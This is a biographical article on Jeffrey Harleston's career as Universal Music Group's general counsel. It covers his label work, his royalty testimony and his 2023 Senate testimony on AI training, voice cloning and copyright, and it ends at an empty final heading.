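# The Career of Jeffrey Harleston, General Counsel of Universal Music Group

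## Legal training and record-label jobs, to 2011

Jeffrey Harleston is an American lawyer and the general counsel of Universal Music Group, the largest music company in the world. He has worked there since 1993, first as a lawyer and then as a manager at its record labels, and he has run its legal work in North America since 2011. In July 2023 he spoke for the company before a US Senate subcommittee on AI and copyright. Music lawyers are involved in debates about AI because developers train song generators, and some text generators, on material that companies like Universal own. It is a legal question whether developers must get permission and pay for this material, and Harleston's department negotiates the permissions and handles the lawsuits.

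### Universal's business and the law around it

Harleston (2023), in *Written Testimony of Jeff Harleston*, listed the company's businesses as recorded music, music publishing, merchandising and audiovisual content. Its record labels include Capitol, Interscope, Republic, Motown, Island, Def Jam and Decca. A label pays for recordings, promotes them and usually owns them. Universal Music Publishing Group manages songs as compositions, regardless of who performs them, and the subsidiary Bravado sells merchandise such as T-shirts. Universal took in about €11.1 billion in 2023, much of it from streaming services that pay for the right to play its catalogue.

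A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the musical work (the melody and words) and one in the sound recording (a particular performance of that work). A singer who covers an old hit makes a new sound recording of an existing musical work. A film producer who wants the original hit on a soundtrack needs a licence from the owner of each copyright, typically a publisher for the song and a label for the recording. Universal may be either or both. A licence is permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for money.

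A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer, responsible for its contracts, lawsuits and legal policy. At a record company, the business and legal affairs department does much of the daily work, negotiating and drafting deals with artists, services and partners and handling disputes. Harleston is Universal's general counsel and also heads this department. According to the UCLA School of Music biography *Jeff Harleston*, he is responsible for all of Universal's business transactions, contracts and lawsuits worldwide, along with its government relations, trade and anti-piracy work.

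Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound after being trained on many existing examples. Training adjusts the model by repeatedly exposing it to those examples, which developers must first copy. Copying a protected work without a licence normally infringes copyright, but US law makes an exception for fair use, which allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Developers who lose a fair use case, or don't want to risk one, need a licence, which Universal sells. In September 2026 Universal Music Group (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a platform on which fans will make remixes and mashups of tracks by participating artists.

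Copyright does not cover the sound of a person's voice, and under US law a new recording that merely imitates an old one does not infringe the old recording's copyright. A singer who objects to an imitation has to rely on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the use of their name, image, likeness or voice. In 2023 that right existed in the US only under state law, so a singer's protection varied by state.

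### Williams, advertising and law

Harleston is from Boston. He was 55 when Mitchell (2016) profiled him in Billboard that October, in *Jeffrey Harleston*, so he was born in 1960 or 1961. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Williams College, then worked in New York as an account executive at the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi Compton, managing the agency's dealings with clients. He left to study law at the University of California, Berkeley, whose law school was then called Boalt Hall, and earned a J.D.

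The order of those early steps comes from ADCOLOR's *Jeffrey S. Harleston* (2021), a biography from an organisation that gives awards for diversity in the creative industries. Nearly the same text accompanies *B.S.ing with Jeff Harleston*, a podcast from the legal recruiting firm Major, Lindsey & Africa, and much of it also appears in the UCLA biography. All three are very likely based on one text that Universal or Harleston supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. None of them gives dates for the degrees or the advertising job.

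After law school he worked at two large corporate firms, Morrison & Foerster in San Francisco and Covington & Burling in Washington. Universal Music Group (2011) named both in the announcement of his promotion to general counsel, again without dates, and later biographies mention only Covington. He was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, and at Covington he was a litigator. Litigators handle lawsuits, and a young one can spend years on documents and depositions without drafting a deal.

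### The Iran-Contra office

Harleston's best-documented work before music was in Washington, as an associate independent counsel in the Iran-Contra investigation. In 1985 and 1986, Reagan administration officials secretly sold American weapons to Iran, despite an embargo, hoping to free hostages in the Middle East. From 1984, the administration also secretly continued to support the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, after Congress had prohibited military aid to them. Officials diverted money from the Iran arms sales to fund the contras.

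In December 1986 a panel of federal appeals judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel, a prosecutor outside the Justice Department's usual chain of command. He was to investigate the arms shipments, their financing, the diversion of the proceeds and the support for the rebels. *Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993) lists 14 people whom his office charged, some for illegal use of money during the operations and others for lying and obstruction after the story became public. Eleven were convicted or pleaded guilty. Appeals courts reversed the convictions of two of them, the White House aides Oliver North and John Poindexter, because both had testified to Congress under immunity and that testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. The case against a twelfth defendant collapsed when the government refused to declassify evidence.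 President George H. W. Bush pardoned the last two defendants before trial, one of whom was the former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

Walsh had expected to need only ten full-time associate counsel and some part-time senior lawyers, which the Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation* describes as a serious underestimate. He split the work among three teams. One investigated the White House, the National Security Council and the Justice Department, another the CIA and the State Department, and the third traced the money and investigated the Pentagon. The lawyers demanded documents, interviewed witnesses and presented evidence to grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether to indict. They also negotiated with lesser figures. A witness who wanted immunity normally had to make a "proffer" first, a detailed outline of their testimony, and the office then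 decided whether the testimony justified immunity.

By the later years the job had become mainly a search for documents. Witnesses' memories had faded, and most of the important ones were reluctant to tell the truth until a lawyer showed them a document they could not explain away. In 1990 the office went through some 12,000 pages of notes by Charles Hill, an assistant to the secretary of state. In one of them Hill had written down a remark that Weinberger took notes and had never had to hand them over. Weinberger denied keeping any for the relevant years but let investigators look through his papers at the Library of Congress. They first searched the classified section. In late 1991 they found about 7,000 handwritten pages in the unclassified section, nearly 1,700 of them from 1985 and 1986. The notes contradicted his testimony, and he was indicted in June 1992.

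Harleston's own part in this work is unclear. Walsh thanked "Jeffrey S. Harleston" among 17 lawyers who helped prepare the final report, which is stronger evidence than a company biography because Walsh had no reason to promote him. The company and award biographies give his title but don't mention a team, witness or trial. The office devoted itself to drafting the report and to the pending trials in September 1992, and Walsh submitted the report in August 1993, so Harleston was probably there for some of that period. The office was small by then. The Los Angeles Times (1991) had counted seven full-time attorneys in September 1991, down from 28 at the peak in early 1987.

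Harleston's job in advertising came before his work "investigating government misdeeds", which *Rainmakers*, a profile in the music trade publication HITS Daily Double, describes as the start of his career.

### A litigator at MCA

Harleston moved to Los Angeles to work in music after a law-school classmate called him, according to an account Berklee (2020) published after he spoke at the Boston music college. He knew almost nothing about entertainment law and had never negotiated a contract. Berklee dated this to the mid-1990s, but it also credited him in February 2020 with 27 years in the business, which implies that he started in 1993, the year given in Universal's own announcement.

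Harleston joined MCA Music Entertainment in 1993, his first music-industry job on record. The company had used that name since 1989 and traced its American business to a branch of Decca Records founded in 1934. It became Universal Music Group in December 1996, so a biography that has him joining Universal in 1993 describes the same job as one that has him joining MCA. In 1998 its owner, the Canadian drinks company Seagram, bought the rival PolyGram for $10.6 billion and combined the two music businesses. Much of Universal's present size dates from that merger. The French media group Vivendi owned Universal by 2011, and Universal's shares now trade in Amsterdam.

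MCA was the name of both a parent company and a label, which can cause confusion. Harleston worked at the label, MCA Records, which kept its name for some years after the parent company dropped it. Its roster in his time included Mary J. Blige, New Edition and Common. Universal Music Group listed one of his posts as vice president of business and legal affairs for "MCA Music". Mitchell and the award biography describe him as senior vice president at MCA Records, and Mitchell says he joined at that rank. The company's version is more reliable. The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is that he was promoted after he joined, since a lawyer with no contract experience would have been an unlikely hire as senior vice president.

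Unlike most litigation, the work involved setting terms in advance, for artists whose careers had barely started. A recording contract sets the royalty rate, the number of albums the artist owes, who owns the recordings and for how long, and the advance, which the label pays up front and recovers from later royalties. If the record sells, both sides will reread every clause. Hip-hop and R&B also involve licensing samples, because producers build tracks from pieces of older records. Each sample needs two licences, one for the sound recording and one for the underlying song, and if either owner refuses, the track has to change.

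Harleston's work at MCA Records seems to have gone beyond paperwork. In HITS Daily Double's interview *Jeff Harleston*, he said he had brought the rapper Snoop Dogg into the company while he was there. This is his own recollection from some two decades later, and he did not say whether he had found the deal, closed it or both.

### Running Geffen Records

By Harleston's account, Interscope absorbed MCA Records soon after Snoop Dogg's arrival, and he became general manager of Geffen Records under "Jimmy" (Jimmy Iovine, Interscope's head). MCA had bought Geffen in 1990, three years before hiring Harleston. It paid $550 million for the label, which had done about $225 million in business the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Geffen Records Sold in $550-Million Deal*. Since 1999, Geffen had been in the same group as Interscope and A&M within Universal.

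The 2011 announcement gives his title there as executive vice president and general manager. ADCOLOR gives it as "Executive Vice President/Head of Operations", which may be another name for the same job. The announcement lists Blige, Common, Nelly Furtado, Ashlee Simpson, Snoop Dogg and the rock band Angels & Airwaves among the artists he worked with. No account gives the job's start or end date. Mitchell wrote only that it lasted several years. Harleston mentioned one datable event, Snoop Dogg's 2004 hit "Drop It Like It's Hot", which he remembered as part of a good run.

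A label's lawyer advises on decisions that someone else makes. If the head of the label wants to sign a singer, the lawyer negotiates the best terms available and warns about the risks, and has done the job well even if the album fails. A general manager is responsible for how the album does. The general manager decides with the creative staff which records to fund and when to release them, keeps the promotion and marketing departments working on the same release, and manages people whose work depends on taste. Harleston described what he looked for in the role years later, when he was temporarily running another Universal label, Def Jam, and had just appointed a general manager there. He told HITS Daily Double that she understood the business as well as people and how to communicate with them, which he saw as the "manager" part of the title. They spoke every morning, every evening and "about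 17 times in between".

Harleston held the Geffen job at a bad time for record sales. File-sharing had let listeners take music for nothing, and Apple's iTunes store then sold single songs for 99 cents, so customers who wanted one track no longer had to buy the album. He dealt with these changes both at Geffen, where he had a release schedule to fill, and in the legal department. Talking to Berklee in 2020, he compared the industry to a grocery store after someone had forced the back door and a crowd had raided the shelves, and said the labels had to "build a new store".

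After Geffen, he returned to law and joined Universal's corporate legal team. He was senior vice president of business and legal affairs when the company made him general counsel for North America in February 2011.

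## General counsel of Universal from 2011

On 10 February 2011 Harleston took over the North American duties of Michael Ostroff, who had retired in January after 27 years with the company. He reported to Zach Horowitz, Universal's president and chief operating officer. Universal also asked him to help coordinate its government relations, trade and anti-piracy work so that all its divisions followed one strategy. Harleston said in the announcement that change in the business brought an opportunity to "pioneer new business models and deal structures".

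*Testimony of Jeffrey S. Harleston*, his written statement for a 2014 royalty case, puts the start of the job in 2010. February 2011 is the safer date, because the appointment took effect the day the company announced it. The statement also gives dates that the company's biographies leave out. Harleston joined MCA Records as an associate director, headed its legal department by 1999, ran Geffen from 2003 and returned to the corporate office in 2008.

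Harleston's role became worldwide in October 2015. Universal Music Group (2015) announced the change on 29 October, along with his seat on a new ten-member executive management board chaired by the chief executive, Lucian Grainge. The company had already called him its global general counsel two days earlier, when it announced that Nicola Levy would lead the team negotiating its agreements with digital services and report to him. In November it put Eric Berman in charge of public policy and government relations worldwide. Berman reported jointly to Harleston and to Will Tanous, the head of communications, so Harleston shared responsibility for lobbying.

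Mitchell counted more than 26 lawyers under Harleston in 2016, working on lawsuits, transactions, digital services and government relations. Mitchell also credited him with a part in two deals, one with a phone maker and one with a streaming service. The head of a department that size negotiates some deals and supervises others, and press accounts rarely make clear which he did.

### Jay-Z's album on Samsung phones

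Jay-Z announced in a three-minute commercial during the June 2013 NBA finals that Samsung would give away his next album, *Magna Carta Holy Grail*. The first million Galaxy phone owners to download an app would get it on 4 July, three days before the official release, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Magna Carta Holy Grail'*.

Samsung reportedly paid $5 each for the million album downloads, so the record had earned $5 million before any fan bought it. Music Business Journal's *Samsung Ships Out Jay-Z* put the fees for music rights and Jay-Z's endorsement at up to $7.5 million more. Mitchell's $30 million figure for the partnership probably includes Samsung's spending on advertising, which neither Jay-Z nor Universal would have received. The deal gave Samsung a 72-hour head start over every other outlet. Island Def Jam, a Universal division, distributed the album to shops from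 7 July.

Mitchell wrote that Harleston negotiated behind the scenes, while Music Business Journal described Samsung as dealing directly with Jay-Z and bypassing the record label. Both accounts can be true. Even if Samsung bought the copies from Jay-Z, Universal had good reason to negotiate over the timing and size of the giveaway, because Island Def Jam was about to sell an album that a million people would already have. Neither account gives Universal's share of the money or the terms Harleston obtained.

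The free copies given to Samsung's customers did not help the album's chart position because Billboard counted a sale only if a consumer paid at least $3.49, as MusicRow's *Samsung Users Get Jay-Z Album First, But 'Billboard' Won't Count Sales* explained. The album still sold 527,000 copies in its first week and reached number one in the US. It is impossible to tell whether it would have sold more without the giveaway. Music Business Journal doubted that many others could repeat the deal, which needed a superstar and a sponsor with a very large advertising budget.

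### The SoundCloud licence

SoundCloud, a Berlin streaming service, presented a more common problem because anyone could upload audio to it. By January 2016 it carried more than 100 million tracks, including remixes and mashups made by altering or combining existing records. A label that finds its recordings in such uploads can demand their removal, sue the service or grant it a licence. Warner Music had signed a licence in 2014, while Sony had pulled its catalogue in early 2015 and still had no agreement.

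Universal was reportedly close to signing a licensing deal with SoundCloud in the summer of 2015. It waited after PRS for Music, the British society that collects royalties for songwriters, announced that it was suing SoundCloud. *Universal finally agrees SoundCloud licensing deal* (Malt, 2016) reported that the settlement of that lawsuit had cleared the way. Universal signed in January 2016, licensing its recordings and some of its publishing.

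SoundCloud got permission to play Universal's music, and Universal got a share of the advertising revenue from those streams. SoundCloud's content chief said that its deals with the industry would also bring in money from remixes and mashups, according to The Fader's *SoundCloud Reaches Licensing Deal With Universal Music* (2016). International Business Times reported that Universal could withhold parts of its catalogue from non-paying users and control the length of song snippets shared on social networks. Universal also gained access to SoundCloud's promotional tools and data, according to Reuters' *SoundCloud inks licensing deal with Universal Music* (2016).

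Mitchell singled out Universal's right to choose between the free and paid tiers. A free listener brings in only advertising money, usually much less than a subscription, so a label may want to reserve its most popular albums for subscribers to encourage people to pay. A streaming service wants a full catalogue on the free tier to attract listeners it can later persuade to subscribe. Spotify had opposed such restrictions, but in April 2017 it agreed that some new Universal albums could be limited to paying users for two weeks after release (Fortune, 2017).

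Mitchell writes that Harleston "helped" to negotiate the SoundCloud licence. The Music Network noted that Michael Nash, Universal's head of digital strategy, explained the paid tier to the New York Times. Levy's team, which negotiated with digital services, reported to Harleston. Most likely, Nash led on the commercial strategy while Harleston and his lawyers worked out the terms. HITS Daily Double also credits Harleston with a "fundamental part" in partnerships with Spotify, Apple, TikTok and Tencent, but doesn't describe what he did in any of them.

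### Royalty rates and the change to streaming

Universal could not bargain this way with every service. US law lets internet radio stations play any commercially released recording without the owner's permission, as long as listeners cannot pick particular songs and the station pays a set rate. Three Copyright Royalty Judges decide the rate for five years at a time. SoundExchange, a non-profit, collects the money and pays half to the owners of the recordings and half to the performers.

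In 2014, Harleston testified for SoundExchange in the case over rates for 2016 to 2020. He argued that record companies bear a risk that the services do not. A label recovers an artist's advance and the recording costs only if the music earns enough. Harleston said labels assume that one in ten signed artists will succeed, and the successes have to cover the losses on the rest. Services can play the hits without having paid for the failures, and he thought the price of the music should reflect that difference. Success could also take years. Robin Thicke signed with Interscope at 16 and first topped the US pop chart in 2013, with a song from his sixth album.

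Harleston testified for the side that wanted higher rates, and the one-in-ten figure is a rule of thumb. Universal's spending on artists and marketing is redacted in the public version of the testimony, so outsiders cannot check how large the losses were. Services were also taking risks, and Spotify and Pandora both lost money in those years.

Harleston testified that US music sales had fallen by more than half since 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared. He compared two Eminem albums, *The Marshall Mathers LP* from 2000, which sold more than 10 million copies in the US, and its 2013 sequel, which sold about 2 million. Spotify had just named Eminem its most-streamed artist of all time, so people were still listening, but they were paying for access to music instead of owning copies. A label that had once earned most of its income from record sales now needed every source of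 income it could find.

In February 2020, Harleston told Berklee students that file-sharing and streaming had "changed everything" for listeners as well as labels. Labels could no longer act as gatekeepers who charged standard prices. In the same talk, he compared the labels to a raided grocery store, a comparison that fits file-sharing better than iTunes, because Apple sold its 99-cent songs under licences that the labels had signed. He also encouraged the students to use social media to find fans, since musicians now had many ways to get their work out.

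On 24 January 2020 Harleston received the service award of the Entertainment Law Initiative, a programme of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys. He told lawyers at the lunch that the music business was strong again because "we figured it out", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal’s legal chief Jeff Harleston awarded 2020 Entertainment Law Initiative Service Award* (2020). He also said the industry had not run from change. His account leaves out much of the industry's litigation, including the labels' lawsuits against Napster in 1999 and, from 2003, against thousands of individual file-sharers.

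Harleston also told the lawyers that they had learned to trust one another and that, by working together, they had advanced legislation and helped new services (Recording Academy, 2020). The legislation was probably the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a single blanket licence for streaming and download services to use songs, but not recordings.

Much of that joint work goes through industry bodies. In 2021, ADCOLOR listed him as a board member of two of them, SoundExchange and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group that lobbies and sues on behalf of US record labels. That June, SoundExchange won rate increases of 17% for advertising-funded services and 8% for subscription services. Billboard's *Revealed* (2022) described two recent RIAA cases. The labels won $83 million in damages over a Russian stream-ripping operation, which turned online streams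 into files that people could keep, and a court found the mixtape site Spinrilla liable for infringement. Board members help oversee such organisations, but no account credits Harleston with running these cases.

### The Task Force for Meaningful Change

The 2020 award was mainly for charity work, some of it for older rhythm and blues musicians. Harleston said he believed he was the first African American to receive it in the event's 22 years. He had also helped found the Universal/Motown Fund, a $2 million endowment that gives financial help to artists active from the 1950s to the 1970s.

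In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Grainge asked Harleston and Ethiopia Habtemariam, the president of Motown Records, to lead a Task Force for Meaningful Change inside Universal, with $25 million to spend. Their memo to staff, which appears in HITS Daily Double's *Harleston, Habtemariam Launch UMG Task Force*, set out six areas of work, including charitable giving, changing public policy, and recruiting and promoting a more diverse workforce, especially in senior jobs. The first grants went to 11 organisations, among them the Equal Justice Initiative and The Bail Project. Some of Universal's lawyers also organised free legal work for criminal justice reform groups.

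Harleston also raised a problem close to his own department's work, telling HITS Daily Double that the industry had to reckon with the contracts that Black artists had signed in the past, "or in some instances probably didn't even sign", and with their treatment in business. The memo's six areas did not include a review of old contracts. Universal later hired a political scientist to manage the group and added a third co-chair, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Dr. Menna Demessie appointed SVP and Executive Director*.

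### Interim head of Def Jam

By the time of the memo, Harleston was also running Def Jam, a label founded in New York in 1984 that had released records by LL Cool J, Public Enemy and Jay-Z. On 24 February 2020, HITS Daily Double (2020) reported that the label's head, Paul Rosenberg, was leaving to start a new label with Universal and concentrate on managing Eminem. Harleston would remain general counsel and serve as Def Jam's interim head until the company found a successor. The search lasted much longer than an interim appointment suggests. He had managed a label before, at Geffen.

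The best evidence of what he did there is an interview he gave to HITS Daily Double after almost 16 months in the job. He had recently hired Snoop Dogg as a consultant to advise on artists, the label's brand and its connection with fans. Harleston said the idea came entirely from Snoop Dogg, who had phoned about another musician, asked what was happening at Def Jam and called back the next day to ask how to get involved. Harleston agreed because he wanted new energy at the label. Snoop Dogg reported to him and Grainge, according to uDiscover Music.

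Harleston chose Nicki Farag as general manager. She had been at Def Jam for 18 years and had run its promotion team, and he thought her long service mattered for continuity because the label had changed leaders several times in a decade. The label's stars included Justin Bieber and Kanye West, but Harleston said the priority was establishing newer artists such as Kaash Paige, 070 Shake and Fredo Bang. He cited the singer Jhené Aiko, who had been with the label for about eight years, as an example of how long that can take.

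On 10 August 2021 Def Jam (2021) announced that Tunji Balogun, an executive at the rival label RCA, would become chairman and chief executive. Harleston said it had been an honour to "lead and grow" the label. In September Universal listed its shares on the Amsterdam stock exchange, and Harleston told Billboard he was proud of his legal team's "key role" in the preparations. Balogun took over Def Jam on 1 January 2022, after Harleston had held both jobs for more than 22 months.

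## How AI reached his desk, and the 2023 Senate testimony

Universal and its artists used AI for years before it became a problem for the company's lawyers. Ingrooves, a Universal company, held three patents on AI for marketing independent artists. In the studio, Apple's Logic Pro X could generate drum tracks, and Captain Plugins could generate chord progressions. Universal also used AI to help make recordings in Dolby Atmos, a format that places sounds around the listener. Harleston later listed these tools, none of which imitated a star's voice, for the Senate as examples of responsible use.

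In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, both Universal artists. It went viral, and Spotify and Apple Music took it down. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee credited Universal with getting the song removed, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). Harleston did not correct her or describe his own part in the removal. Universal's legal position was awkward because it could not claim copyright in the sound of the two men's voices. Harleston told Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that lawmakers could help platforms remove deepfakes by giving them "a hook beyond copyright".

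Harleston also wrote that his "edict" as general counsel was that Universal respects other people's copyrights as well as its own, and so avoids AI tools it believes were trained illegally. An internal team applies this rule by reviewing projects and tools. He did not say who sits on the team or whether it has ever rejected a tool. The rule depends on what Universal believes about a tool's training, and he complained in the same testimony that developers keep this hidden.

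### The case for consent

On 12 July 2023 the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee held its second hearing on AI in two months. Its chairman, Chris Coons of Delaware, opened by playing a version of "New York, New York" with lyrics by ChatGPT and an AI imitation of Frank Sinatra's voice, made with the rights holders' permission. Harleston, whose company represents Sinatra's music, spoke last of five witnesses. Two other witnesses disagreed with him about AI training: Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, and Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

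Harleston mainly argued that AI can be very good for artists if they agree to its use, and that developers must not take their work, names or voices without permission. He said companies had trained models on Universal's recordings, lyrics and cover art without authorization, sometimes getting the material from sources that allow only personal use.

Harleston's example of consent was Lee Hyun, a South Korean singer whose music Universal distributes. Lee released a single in six languages on the same day, all in his own voice, using an AI system trained on his vocals. In later written replies, Harleston said seven languages, perhaps because he counted Lee's own language separately. The example shows that a singer can benefit from a model of his own voice, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a developer could license the thousands of catalogues that a general song generator might learn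 from.

Harleston asked Congress for a federal right of publicity, access to records of what developers use for training, and labels on content made entirely by AI. He thought existing law already prohibited training on copyrighted work without permission, so he did not ask for a new copyright rule on it. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music calls for federal publicity right and more transparency* (2023) noted that some AI companies disagreed with that interpretation.

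### Whether training needs permission

Harleston called unlicensed training "blatant infringement" and was astonished that anyone had to litigate it. No US court had yet ruled on generative AI training, and Sag told the senators that such training is usually fair use.

Sag started from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or abstractions. Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works for search engines, plagiarism detectors and the reverse engineering of software, because these uses did not pass the original expression on to a new audience. Sag put training in the same category. A well-trained model learns patterns from its examples, much as a student does, and normally keeps no copy of them. Developers do copy works when they assemble and process the training data, but Sag thought fair use covers this copying as long as the model's output does not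 resemble the originals too closely.

Sag wrote in *Answers to Questions* that this defence of training would fail if ordinary use of a model produced infringing output. He considered such output extremely rare, except with copyrighted characters. It can occur when developers fail to remove duplicates from the training data or when a user asks for it. He suggested an optional safe harbour that would give legal protection to developers who follow good practice on such matters. He told the hearing that developers would move work abroad if the law became too strict.

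Blackburn asked Sag whether training could still be fair use if the output competes with human work. He said commercial replacement was not the test. Courts had let companies copy software to learn how to make compatible products, even ones that competed with the original, because the new products contained none of the original's protected expression.

In his written replies to Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the subcommittee's senior Republican, Harleston compared training to stealing everything of value from a business and using it to start a competitor (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*). For Sag, the harm that counted was the reuse of an artist's expression, while Harleston also included the sales an artist loses to AI trained on their work for free. A song generator is a harder case for Sag than a search engine, since people may listen to its output instead of the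 music it was trained on. Fair use does consider the effect on the market, and judges have since disagreed about how broadly that applies.

Tillis had also asked how AI music compares with sampling. Harleston replied that labels normally clear samples with the owners first, while AI developers had taken entire catalogues without asking. The comparison supports his view of how businesses ought to behave, but it is weaker as a legal argument because most AI output, unlike a record that uses a sample, contains no recognisable piece of any particular recording.

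Harleston wrote that whoever trains a model on protected works without permission is liable for that copying. He added that a user whose prompt produced protected material would not automatically be liable, but might be after using the result or deliberately asking for an infringing work. Sag thought liability for outputs would depend on whether courts regard the user or the company as making the copy.

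### Opt-outs and the streaming precedent

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked Harleston whether a company should need consent for every artist's work before training on it. "In a very short answer, yes," he said. When she mentioned the billions of items that developers use, he pointed to the licensed streaming services, which take in millions of songs every week. Labels had learned to identify and license the recording and the composition in each track. Harleston added in writing that the industry already exchanges ownership data in a standard format, which it could also use to deliver recordings to AI developers.

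The streaming precedent is good evidence that a developer can find the owners of commercial music and make deals with them. It is weaker evidence for text and images from the open web, where there may be no record of who owns what. Payment is also harder for song generators than for streaming services, which can count plays and divide the money accordingly. A generator does not normally track which recordings influenced a new song, and Harleston did not propose a formula for dividing the money.

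Brooks defended Stability's use of images it had no arrangement to pay for. The company had trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion images, chosen from a public dataset of five billion. He argued that large, varied training data makes models safer and more effective. The dataset's compilers had respected robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated programs may collect. Stability also let artists opt out, and had received requests covering more than 160 million images.

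Senator Alex Padilla of California asked how a model could unlearn a work after its owner objected. Brooks said Stability left such works out when it trained a new model from a new dataset. If the company only adjusted an earlier model, that model might keep what it had already learned. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who also testified, said this was why developers should ask first.

Harleston said it would be hard for artists to opt out if they didn't know what was in the training data. This objection was weaker against Stability, whose dataset anyone could search, than against companies that disclosed nothing. Robots.txt has another weakness for music, because the owner of the website controls it. If a stranger uploads a Universal recording to a site that permits collection, the robots.txt file on Universal's own site doesn't apply to that copy.

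Adobe's Dana Rao gave Harleston some support. The company had trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed stock photographs, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. Rao said Adobe needed more engineering to get good results from a smaller dataset. But Adobe already had a large stock-photo business, so it started from a better position than most developers.

Harleston returned to the issue while answering a question from Klobuchar about something else, telling her that it was "killing" him. Some artists refuse a licence for reasons other than money, he said, and the Beatles had stayed off streaming services until seven or eight years earlier. Under an opt-out system, artists like them would have to find and object to each new use.

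Harleston was less clear about whose consent he meant. Hirono asked about the artist or originator, and he said yes. But Universal usually owns the recordings, so under copyright law a developer needs the label's permission to use them, and the artist's contract determines whether the artist has a say. Harleston also endorsed the principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 140 creative organisations. Those principles call for permission from "all rights holders". He did not say what should happen if a label wants to license a recording and the artist doesn't.

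### How a cloned voice might break the law

Harleston argued that AI imitations can breach several laws at once, using voice cloning as his example. To put a famous singer's voice on a cover of another artist's hit, someone first needs recordings of the singer. Software then separates the singing from the instruments to produce a "vocal stem". Harleston argued that this extraction already infringes the recording's copyright by reproducing part of it. Training a model on the stem requires further copies, which he said infringe the copyrights in both the recording and the song being sung.

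Harleston argued that if the person saved the recordings from a streaming service with stream-ripping software, they also breached section 1201 of US copyright law. That section bans the act of bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a protected work, but not one that only prevents copying, so a claim against a stream-ripper depends on how the service protects its music.

Section 1202 protects the information attached to a work, such as its title, performer, owner and terms of use. It prohibits removing or altering this information without permission if the person knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will enable or hide infringement. Harleston said a cloner might breach it by stripping the information from the original recording or losing it during the process. An owner might struggle to prove the required knowledge if the software left the information out of a new file.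 Harleston also called breaches of sections 1201 and 1202 infringement, but they are separate from copyright infringement.

He went further and wrote that a cloned cover infringes both the song and the original recording. An unlicensed cover can infringe the song, but it infringes the recording only if it contains some of the original sound, such as the backing music. His strongest copyright claims therefore concern the copying done before the track is finished, and a court might excuse some of that as fair use.

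A right of publicity would cover the imitation itself. Klobuchar noted that only about half the states had such laws, and Harleston told Blackburn that they were inconsistent. He wanted a federal right that would override state law and count as intellectual property. He didn't explain why that status was so important, but one likely reason is that the federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts makes an exception for intellectual property claims.

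Harleston also rejected the comparison with human impersonators because a model can produce unlimited recordings that compete with the real singer. Brooks accepted that Congress might need to set rules on improper uses of a person's likeness, especially their voice, but wanted to leave people free to experiment with style.

Coons asked what remedy such a law should provide. Harleston wanted victims to be able to sue, even where the imitation was not commercial. He said some Universal artists had heard deepfakes of their voices singing lyrics they would never have sung, and that it could be difficult to explain that it wasn't them. Sag thought the right should protect ordinary people too. He supported compensation for actual losses and court orders to stop the imitation, but warned against statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the amount lost. He called them a "honeypot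 for opportunistic lawyers". Harleston did not say whether he wanted statutory damages.

### Training records, labels and AI-made parts

Harleston called the lack of training records a "Catch-22" because copyright owners could not sue without proof that a developer had used their works, but could get that proof only by suing and obtaining the developer's documents. This overstates the rule, since a plaintiff in a US court needs only a plausible claim to start a case and can look for proof later. The cost of suing is still an obstacle, especially for a musician without a legal department. Harleston wanted developers to disclose everything they had used and rejected any exception for trade secrets.

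Despite their dispute over fair use, Sag agreed with some of this. He proposed that developers relying on fair use should record every protected work they copy, including works they later leave out of training. They would also publish a summary, give people an easy way to check for their own works and let a government agency audit the data. But he accepted that the full list could be a legitimate trade secret or reveal personal information.

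They also both supported labels in principle. Tillis cited a survey in which nearly 80% of consumers wanted companies to disclose the use of AI. Harleston asked for labels on "fully" AI-generated content in his prepared testimony, then extended this to works "substantially generated by AI" in his later replies. The broader wording would cover many more songs and raise the question of how much AI use requires a label. Sag gave the example of a person who writes something and then edits it with AI. Harleston added that a label would not make up for unauthorized training or unauthorized use of someone's voice.

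Harleston supported the Copyright Office's position that copyright protection requires human creativity. He told Coons that if an artist used AI for one part of a song, the song would have a copyright but that part would not be protected, so anyone could sample it. When asked whether AI would replace studio musicians and background singers, Harleston said he knew of a few cases but that the practice was not in Universal's interest, because the company could not get copyright in those parts of the recording.

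Harleston also praised the record-keeping and labelling proposals in the EU's AI Act, then a bill, and advised Congress to avoid copyright exceptions for data analysis like those in Japan and Singapore.

### The three requests in late 2026

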